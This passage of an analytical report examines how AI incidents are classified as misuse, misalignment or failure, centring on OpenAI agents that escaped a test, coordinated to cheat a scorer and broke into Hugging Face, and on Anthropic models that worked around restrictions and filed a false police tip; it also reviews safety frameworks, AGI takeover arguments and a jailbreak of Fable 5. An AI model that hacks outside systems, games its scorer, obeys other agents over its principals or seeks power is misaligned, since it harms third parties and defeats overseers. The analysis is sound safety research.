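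OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that its models were responsible. They had used previously unknown software flaws to escape the test environment. They then used leaked credentials and more flaws to enter Hugging Face and look for the test's answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks to measure their full ability.

Now that the responsible party was known to be a well-known company, people could ask it for things they could not have asked of an unknown attacker. OpenAI promised tighter controls on its research systems and gave Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defence. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted more, and asked for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence and the release of the details of the hack.

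The investigators changed too. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check what the agents had done. It also brought in METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, to assess the models' behaviour. On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026).

### Misaligned models

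OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". METR and Redwood's findings, published the same day and summarised in Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), support that description. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

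Most of the agents already had the answer they needed. They had read the test's published materials and expected that the scorer might reject an answer they had got by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

The agents' written reasoning matters more for the label. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against its goal. Others called the activity "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Recognising the problem and carrying on looks like misalignment. The label is less clear for agents that accepted another agent's message as permission.

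According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so they could investigate why the agents cheated. It did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, which had failed to stop the cheating, or the company's plans to repair them.

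Public officials investigated OpenAI's own conduct. Two days before OpenAI used the word "misaligned" in its August account, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena over the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*) and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). California and Delaware also issued subpoenas. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that developers must ensure their models do not "perpetrate or enable cyberattacks" (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). That wording covers both a model that attacks on its own and one that helps a criminal, so Bonta's office could investigate without first deciding whether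 the incident was system failure or misuse.

The choice of label matters more in criminal law, which usually depends on intent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether a company could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, for the actions of an AI agent. The essay *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* argues that the breach "looks exactly like a crime", since the law requires deliberate access without permission but no malice. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins points out that the hacker must act knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the same acts by a person would probably have been illegal, and suggests that Britain may need an offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system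 that can do such harm. The label "misaligned" could therefore help OpenAI against a criminal charge, by suggesting that nobody there wanted the attack, but also strengthen the case that it controlled its models poorly.

### Which remedies depended on the label

OpenAI's August commitments fall into two main groups, and some belong to both. The last column indicates whether OpenAI would have had reason to adopt each measure if an unknown outsider had attacked Hugging Face.

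| Commitment | Kind | Would the first label have led to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Run risky code in isolated virtual machines with few routes to the internet | Security | Partly: isolation slows intruders, but the main purpose is to contain OpenAI's own agents |
| Use AI models to test the company's defences continuously | Security | Yes |
| Monitor research networks and machines more closely | Security | Yes |
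| Build tools to shut down evaluations quickly | Security | No |
| Reward models for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken or impossible | Alignment | No |
| Train agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, including from other agents | Alignment | No |
| Train agents to keep to their task and permissions during long jobs | Alignment | No |
| Test the alignment of internal models that the company never plans to release | Alignment | No |
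| Monitor models' written reasoning during training and tests, and pause the activity if staff can't rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes | Both | No |
| Decide who must respond to misaligned behaviour and who can stop a run | Both | No |

Hugging Face's response supports these answers. When the incident had its first label, Hugging Face listed only fixes to its software, machines, credentials and alarms. An outsider's attack would have given OpenAI a reason to strengthen its defences, but not to change how it rewarded its models.

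OpenAI had also treated the agents' behaviour as a security problem before the breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that it did not need to be stopped. When the agents' activity caused a server outage in early July, OpenAI opened a security incident, removed credentials, blocked the known flaws and rebuilt the server. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents got onto the internet again the next day.

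Those repairs blocked the agents' old route without changing what made them look for one. OpenAI later acknowledged that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and added a procedure for misalignment to its incident plan. This is the strongest evidence in the case that a label affected a decision. It isn't conclusive, because the people in charge of the response had not understood the significance of the message board, and a more thorough security repair might have kept the agents in.

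The evidence that the word "misaligned" led to the later alignment measures is weaker. OpenAI had already promised on 21 July to strengthen alignment, once it knew the agents were its own, and that discovery probably mattered more than the word. OpenAI also said that many of the methods were in development well before the incident and that it was preparing for a more capable model, Astra.

### Whether the people caused it

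Some people thought neither misuse nor misalignment described the incident well, because OpenAI had told its models to hack things and had reduced the safeguards that might have stopped them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* acknowledges this, and that some experts thought OpenAI had botched the test environment. But it argues that people who play down the event as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point.

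OpenAI's figures show that the setting mattered greatly. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In a test after the incident, giving the models the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could cut their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An agent with an impossible task, a large budget and few restraints was much more likely to cause trouble.

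Still, OpenAI had asked the agents to attack practice targets, and some of them understood that this did not include outside systems. One wrote, "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF." It paused, then continued after another agent posted a message giving it permission. Other agents in the same setting refused to join, so the setting alone cannot explain why some took part.

Calling this misuse would be a stretch in either sense, since OpenAI's staff did not want to harm Hugging Face and ran the test in a way their employer allowed. System failure fits, because OpenAI's safeguards were weak and some of its agents were misaligned. But explaining the breach by misalignment alone would repeat the mistake of commentators on the Uber crash, who looked no further than the vision software. OpenAI had a good reason to reduce refusals, since testers can't measure how well a model hacks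 if it refuses to. It had much less reason to leave the agents' reasoning unmonitored. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, although such an estimate is easier to make once you know what to look for.

### Claude on other people's websites

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had compromised real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without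 internet access. If the models believed this, they were mistaken about their environment, which is a system failure but not misalignment.

Although the configuration was blamed, Anthropic went beyond the obvious remedy of disconnecting the internet and also prepared for models that misbehave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's action when the model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or when it unexpectedly gets online. Anthropic also paused some training and cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

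Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes further cases on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. That is closer to misalignment than the July cases, but it does not prove that the model understood its developer would object. The word "unintended" applies whether or not it did. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a remedy that works regardless of what the model understood.

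In one case, in Philadelphia, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website in July, and the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October report, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. A false tip in a murder case can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, so the police had reason to want to know sooner.

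### If nobody had found the source

Without the matching credentials, the Hugging Face breach would probably have entered the incident databases as misuse by an unknown attacker. OpenAI would still have found agents attacking its own network on 19 July, and might have changed the agents' training as a result. But Hugging Face would have had nobody to ask for compensation, and the states would have had no reason to subpoena OpenAI over the breach. The Philadelphia tip would have stayed in the spam, where a false tip from a human prankster might also have ended up. The three organisations in Anthropic's July cases might have recorded ordinary hacking, if they had noticed anything.

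To classify such an event, an outsider has to know whose computers the agent ran on, which model powered it, and whether anyone wanted it to do what it did. Hugging Face could not determine these things despite having more than 17,000 recorded events. The third is the hardest to determine because the best evidence is in the agent's instructions and reasoning, and usually only the developer or operator has those records. Someone running an open-weight model at home may not keep them.

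Some incidents now attributed to unknown attackers may therefore be system failures. System failures are unlikely to be the majority, since many criminals have the motive and the tools. But they may be more common than the known cases suggest, because nobody knew how many OpenAI had caused until it searched its records. According to Duball, the company had sent notices about "misaligned activity" to 100 outside organisations by 30 September.

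Even a few wrong labels could substantially change the misalignment total, which was eight at most. If eight of the 283 misuse incidents counted in the previous section were really caused by agents acting against their developers' wishes, the misalignment total would at least double, while the misuse total would fall by only 3%.

Editors could reduce this problem by leaving intent blank until someone identifies the source. Victims could send stolen credentials and server names to the large AI developers and ask them to search their logs, since such a match solved the Hugging Face case. The same logs would help with the opposite error, mistaking misuse for system failure. A criminal who ordered a break-in can claim that the agent acted alone, now that agents have broken into companies without orders.

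## How AI companies divide safety work between bad users and failing systems

Editors and investigators classify incidents after they happen, but AI companies also sort harms in advance, when they decide which safeguards to build and which problems to leave to others.

### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Google DeepMind published one of the clearest accounts of this sorting in April 2025. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain how the company plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to be AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of mental work. The lead author is the Rohin Shah who disagreed with Krueger about the word "accident". The plan groups risks mainly by who, if anyone, has bad intent:

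| Area | Who has bad intent | What happens | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | A hacker uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure | Refusal training, monitoring, limits on access, protection against theft of the model |
| Misalignment | The AI | A model gives its overseers convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Better oversight during training; treating the model as an untrusted insider |
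| Mistakes | Nobody | An AI running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance | Ordinary safety engineering |
| Structural risks | No single actor is at fault | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact in a harmful way | New norms and institutions |

Shah and colleagues chose these groups because different adversaries call for different safeguards. Closing an account stops a fraudster but not a model that deceives its developer. Training a model to be honest doesn't stop a thief who copies it and trains the honesty out.

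Their "misuse" covers only malicious use that causes harm the developer did not want. Making a fake nude picture with a "nudify" app therefore fits none of the four areas, since the developer built the app for that purpose. Their "misalignment" is broad, because they stretch "knowingly" to cover a bias that a model has learned as a kind of instinct. They also include a model that sincerely believes, because of its training, that a harmful act is good. Many engineers would call either of these a mistake.

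Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the areas overlap and leave gaps. Their example is a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights. They expect developers can mostly handle such a case by combining misuse and misalignment safeguards. Monitoring and access limits appear in both of their strategies, because a monitor can block an attack on a power company without establishing whether the idea came from a hacker or the model.

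### Whether mistakes can be left out

The plan covers misuse and misalignment but leaves out mistakes and structural risks. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well on AI mistakes. They name four remedies: more capable AI, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, automatic checks on its actions, and gradual release. They leave out structural risks, which they call a much bigger category, because each one tends to need its own solution, often a norm or institution that no developer can create alone.

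For severe harm, the case for giving mistakes lower priority is fairly strong, because attackers look for ways around safeguards and misaligned models might too, while mistakes involve no such search. But the record of human error may understate the risk from AI mistakes. Copies of one model could all make the same mistake at once, whereas engineers at different power stations make different mistakes on different days. Releasing models gradually would help reduce that risk. The remedies also depend on people applying them under pressure. Uber's engineers switched off an emergency brake, so a company that sets structural risks aside can't assume that ordinary engineering will handle mistakes.

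The argument doesn't work for lesser harm. AI failures were the most common mechanism in Hoffmann's sample of incidents, and small mistakes add up. Suppose a chatbot answers ten million medical questions a month, one answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, and one in 50 of the people who receive such an answer ends up in hospital. That would put 20 people in hospital a month, or 240 a year, although no single incident would count as severe.

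Shah and colleagues limit the plan to severe harm because such harm is too serious to let happen before choosing a remedy, and they say that other risks matter too. But that limit makes the plan a poor guide to how much a company should spend on addressing mistakes overall.

### What triggers a safeguard

AI companies turn categories like these into rules in their safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger safeguards. The rules usually depend on what a model can do rather than what it has done, so the company can act before anyone gets hurt.

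Three companies' current frameworks are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's law and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the table, "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

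| Framework | Trigger for safeguards against bad users | Trigger for safeguards against misaligned systems | Where other harm goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | High ability in biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks | High ability in cyberattacks, before large-scale use inside OpenAI | Other safety work, such as rules for how models behave |
| OpenAI, Governance | Risk tiers for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks | Risk tiers for loss of control, based on autonomy and deception | An incident response plan with a broader scope |
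| Anthropic | Ability to help people make chemical or biological weapons | Heavy reliance on a model that has access to sensitive assets and some ability to act alone and deceive | Usage policy, research on effects on society |
| Google DeepMind | Ability to help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight | Google's other responsibility practices |

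OpenAI's staff plan separately for malicious users and misaligned models. To address the risk from a malicious user, they might show that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitors catch abusers in time, or that only trusted people have access. To address the risk from a misaligned model, they might show that it can't cause harm on its own, that it reliably follows instructions, or that it lacks the permissions it would need.

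The label also affects where companies apply safeguards. Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company, but it also checks high-risk internal uses for misalignment. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for models with a High rating for cyberattacks. A High rating for biological weapons triggers misuse safeguards and tighter security, while a High rating for speeding up AI research triggers only tighter security. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to internal use but calls the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate.

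OpenAI's rule on internal use had been in place for 15 months when its agents escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. Having this category in its rules did not prevent the break-in, and it is unclear whether the company counted the test as large-scale internal use.

Anthropic's threshold for misalignment depends on both what a model can do and how people use it. This is sensible, because even a deceptive model can do little damage if nobody relies on it or gives it access to anything important. A fourth threshold, for AI that automates research, covers both misuse and misalignment, since such a model could help a hostile government or pursue dangerous goals of its own.

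### Harm without an adversary

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The framework defines "severe" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The wrong medical answers would fail at least two of these tests, because no single mistake is severe and people could find dangerous medical advice long before chatbots existed. They are non-adversarial harm, in which neither the user nor the AI is trying to hurt others or defeat the system. The fake bank messages that cost the retired teacher £9,000 involved an adversary, but they also fall far below the threshold. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers lesser harms, but no threshold in this framework would make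 it delay a release because of them.

Persuasion is a harder case, and the companies have disagreed about it. OpenAI's first framework included persuasion, and its Critical threshold described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The company moved persuasion out of the framework in April 2025, arguing that the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It now relies on rules against political manipulation and on investigations of people who use its products for influence campaigns. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI is still responsible even if society also needs to respond.

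Five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its framework. Google classifies the risk as misuse, although its threshold is a model's ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A chatbot with that ability could use it on lonely users because its training had rewarded long conversations, even with no bad user involved. Google's tests might detect the ability in either case, but a team that expects a bad user may respond by checking who has access when it should be changing what the training rewards.

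Manipulation returned to OpenAI's official risk categories in the Governance Framework, most likely because of the European code. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The framework sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It covers CBRN accidents as well as attacks, so unintended harm can count. But the deaths or damage must come from a single incident, so 240 people hospitalized as a result of 240 separate conversations would still not count, even if they all died.

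Companies can choose to include harm from ordinary use in their safety frameworks. Silva and Oduro (2026) note in *Whose Safety?* that Cohere's framework covers harm in "ordinary, non-malicious use", including discriminatory outcomes. Nvidia's requires an independent ethics committee to review unlawful discrimination at scale.

In its policy, Anthropic treats structural risk as a reason to promise less. Since February 2026, it has separated the measures it plans to take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of whether the risk would stay about the same if one organisation behaved differently. That may well be true of a pause, but any company with competitors can make the same argument, so a company that makes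 it should give evidence about what its competitors would do.

### A threshold in use

OpenAI's response to its model Astra is the best evidence that a framework can change a decision. In August 2026, before Astra's release, staff concluded that they could not rule out that the model had a Critical ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring for risky actions and misalignment whenever Astra was used as an agent.

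OpenAI presents these measures as a consequence of the possible Critical rating, and the pause is hard to explain without it. The reason for the monitoring is less clear, because OpenAI announced it 17 days after admitting that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. That break-in gave the company a strong reason to watch for misalignment whatever Astra's rating. The pause was only partial. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, but it had not confirmed that Astra was Critical.

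### What companies report

Companies have reported on bad users more regularly than on their own systems' failures, although the gap has narrowed. In October 2024, OpenAI said in *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) that it had disrupted more than 20 operations since the start of that year. It then published further reports every four months through February 2026.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten cases, including a probable job scam from Cambodia and influence campaigns with possible links to Russia and Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes fraudsters who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by non-native speakers. Such reports are useful because each company may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that attackers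 often combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) criticised company disclosures as sporadic and almost exclusively about malicious use. They wanted companies to report equally on profitable uses that can do as much harm. The reason they offered for the imbalance is that detailed records of a model's bias or manipulation could help people sue its maker. A company takes less legal risk by announcing that it has banned a fraudster.

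Since then, Anthropic has begun to publish more about its own systems. In February 2026, it released a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026). It had promised such reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Its current policy also requires a broader Risk Report every three to six months, covering misuse and misalignment together. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes these reports as a gain in transparency but points out that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account.

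A Risk Report mainly estimates what could go wrong, whereas a threat report describes what people did. The closest equivalents to threat reports for system failures are OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of break-ins by their agents, published in response to particular incidents. No company appears to publish regular reports on ordinary mistakes, such as a quarterly count of dangerous medical answers.

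### What researchers study

Research papers suggest a different balance. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, searched for papers on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The study, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found 80:

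| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Using human feedback to train models | 31 |
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness: reliable behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking by AI | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Deliberately built examples of misaligned AI | 1 |
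| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 |
| Controlling AI that may be misaligned | 0 |

Most of these topics serve more than one purpose. Developers can use human feedback, for example, to make a model follow instructions, avoid errors and refuse fraudsters. Only the two papers on unlearning are plainly about misuse, while the seven on power-seeking, honesty and built examples are plainly about misalignment. The companies' published research therefore doesn't prioritise misuse as their threat reports do. But Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may withhold some work on robustness to avoid helping attackers, so the count probably understates research on misuse. The count is also old, and Anthropic's sabotage reports suggest that attention to misalignment has grown since.

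By this count, nobody at the three companies had published a paper on the safety of interacting AI systems, the topic closest to structural risk. Delaney and colleagues considered how much each topic would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. They expected company work to grow little on interacting systems, safety by design, or deliberately built examples of misalignment, and suggested that governments, philanthropists or universities might have to support this work.

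Strauss and colleagues looked at a wider range of harms. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They then searched titles and abstracts for risky uses and problems after release, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and false answers. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' matched.

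The 4% is low partly because it is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, only 16% of which concerned safety or reliability. For the universities, 12% did. The number of papers on these risks equaled about a quarter of the companies' safety and reliability papers and about half of the universities'. The companies' ratio is still lower, but both ratios are rough because many of the papers counted as covering these risks weren't about safety.

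Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, than universities did. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues counted 24 company papers on accuracy and 28 from universities, even though the companies had published fewer than half as many papers overall. On medicine, the counts were 9 and 53. An obvious explanation for the companies' interest in accuracy is that customers notice when a chatbot invents facts and may stop paying for it.

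A newer and much larger count covers the whole field rather than companies. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers published at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research rose from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook research on AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

Part of that gap comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro assigned each paper to only one class. They defined safety as work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control, and they put discrimination and loss of privacy under ethics, so a paper mainly about a racist hiring tool can't count as safety research. They argue that companies and governments already use "safety" this way, and the field's growth under that definition is a real finding.

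### When a more obedient AI helps a bad user

Money spent on preventing misalignment can also make misuse worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue this for a future AGI that far surpasses people and pursues goals. A misaligned AGI has different goals from its designers, and it may try to take control from humanity because power and resources help with almost any goal. An aligned AGI does what the people in charge of it want, and some people want to dominate others. A would-be dictator can't use an AGI that ignores instructions, so solving misalignment may create the risk of misuse.

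Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer two objections to the claim that a misaligned AGI would seek power. The first is that moderate power may serve most goals as well as extreme power, and that a takeover has downsides. They reply that the downsides would be small for an AI much more capable than people, and that more resources always help with a goal that has no limit, such as producing as much pleasure as possible. The second objection is that an AGI might follow habits instead of pursuing a goal. They think it would still need to plan, and that a good planner would see the value of power. They call their argument credible rather than established.

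"Misalignment or Misuse? The AGI Alignment Tradeoff" argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though it doesn't treat this tradeoff as inevitable. For example, training a chatbot to follow instructions carefully makes it a better tool for both honest users and fraudsters.

How much alignment reduces misuse depends on whose wishes the AI follows. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung begin by defining alignment as trying to do what "designers/users" want, which groups the two together. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment by what the developer intended. On their definition, a well-aligned chatbot would refuse the fraudster because its developer would want it to, so better alignment would reduce misuse by customers.

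It would not protect anyone from the developer, or from a thief who retrained a stolen model. Google DeepMind considers its ordinary controls, such as background checks, sufficient against misuse by insiders at its current thresholds. Anthropic goes further, recommending that AI companies restrict what every employee, including the chief executive, can do with AI once it can automate research.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend robustness, good governance and AI control, which limits the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned. Monitoring and restricted permissions can reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment, because they work whether the harmful idea came from a person or the model. This makes it more worrying that Delaney and colleagues counted 31 company papers on human feedback, which can make models more obedient, and none on control.

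### Whether labels steer budgets

None of these studies measures money or staff, so they can't show directly whether companies fund work because of its label or choose labels to suit the work they already fund. Some evidence supports each explanation.

The Astra decision shows that a threshold can redirect work once a company adopts it. Silva and Oduro argue that frameworks have a wider influence because they determine which tests developers build, and those tests affect which research gets funded and published. Their argument is plausible, but their counts don't test it.

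There is also evidence that the safety work came before the categories. Shah and colleagues say they grouped risks that similar remedies could address, so their categories partly reflect what safety teams know how to do. OpenAI's requirement that tracked risks be measurable has a similar effect, since a company can measure only what it has already learned to test. Customer demand also explains the companies' interest in accuracy better than any safety category does, especially since mistakes are outside the scope of Google DeepMind's plan.

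Labels and budgets may also share a cause. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that emphasises existential risk. Delaney and colleagues note that all three companies they studied were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Founders with that aim would probably choose categories that focus on catastrophe and hire people to study it, even if neither decision influenced the other.

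OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own that September. Comparing their work on the subject before and after these decisions could help show whether labels affect safety work. If OpenAI's work shrank after its decision while Google DeepMind's grew, the labels probably had an effect. If both changes began earlier, the companies were probably relabelling decisions they had already made. The data that Strauss and colleagues collected end in March 2025, before either decision. They also include only six company papers on persuasion and related behaviour in five years, so a useful comparison would need staff numbers or budgets, which only the companies have.

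## Whether a jailbreak is an attack by the user or a weakness in the product

AI companies count resistance to jailbreaks among their safeguards against malicious users. Someone who gets past those safeguards has usually broken the company's rules, but the safeguards have also failed. People who deal with jailbreaks interpret them in three ways, and each interpretation leads to a different fix.

| How people read the jailbreak | What counts as a fix | What counts as success |
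|---|---|---|
| The user broke the terms of use | Banning the user | Abusers lose access before they do harm, and the risk of a ban deters others |
| The product has a security vulnerability | Patching the filter | The reported method stops working, and new ones take more effort to find |
| Training did not produce the intended behaviour | Changing the training | The model behaves as intended even on requests that nobody tested |

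### Bans, patches and training

Testing a model's limits can break the developer's terms, whatever the tester's motive. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that "probing for harmful outputs violates developers’ usage policies", and they worry that this deters researchers from reporting what they find. Bans make more sense against people who mean harm. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), when a user seems to be planning to hurt others, the company sends the conversation to a small team trained on its usage policies. The team can ban the account, and the company may tell the police if the threat is imminent. But a ban leaves the weakness in place for the next user, and the maker of an open-weight model can't ban people who run their own copies.

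In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and customers expect the maker to fix it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) have compared reporting jailbreaks to reporting flaws in ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

In June 2026, the American government treated a jailbreak as a dangerous flaw. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 with unusually strict safeguards, because the underlying model was better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Three days after the release, the government barred foreign nationals from using the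 model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut the model down for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the think tank CNAS, adds that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

The order restricted users, but it seems to have ended because of a patch. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that it blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests from honest programmers.

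Anthropic disputed how much this jailbreak mattered. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model" over one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. CNAS, writing before the model returned, described the jailbreak's severity as contested.

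In its August 2025 post, OpenAI described some lapses as a problem with training, explaining that in long conversations "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". CNAS gives a more general reason for such failures. A model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. No model generalises perfectly from its examples, so an attacker can always look for harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

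Changing a model's training is usually slower than patching a filter. Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability reporting programme, arguing that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, pointing to methods that let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Patching can also involve training, as Anthropic's patch for Fable 5 was a newly trained classifier.

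### The arithmetic of banning and patching

Suppose 1,000 malicious users each try 50 times to get a forbidden answer, and each try has a 1% chance of success. The chance that a user succeeds at least once is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.395

so about 395 of them succeed. Several remedies would lower that number:

| Remedy | Users who succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 395 |
| Ban half the users before they start | 198 |
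| Ban half the users, but half of those return with new accounts | 296 |
| Halve the chance per try, to 0.5% | 222 |
| Ban every user after 25 tries | 222 |

Halving the chance of success per try reduces the number of successful users by less than half, because many who would have succeeded two or three times still succeed once. If we count forbidden answers instead, halving the chance works as well as banning half the users at the start. When everyone keeps going after a success, 50,000 tries produce about 500 answers, and either measure leaves about 250. The number of successful users matters more when one answer is enough to do the damage, as with instructions for a weapon, while the number of answers matters more for scam messages, because each one can reach a new victim.

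These figures assume that every try is independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attackers learn from their failures and copy one another. Suppose instead that 1% of users have a method that always works and the rest never succeed. The success rate per try is still 1%, but only ten users get through, and banning those ten would solve the problem for the moment. If one of them publishes the method, all 1,000 users can use it. Banning half would then leave 500 successes, while a patch that blocked the method might leave almost none.

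Banning users and patching the product act on the same jailbreak attempts. Banning everyone after 25 tries has the same result as halving the chance that each try succeeds. Calling the jailbreak an attack or a weakness therefore doesn't change what happened, but it determines whether the abuse team or the engineers have to act.

### When the user is not the attacker

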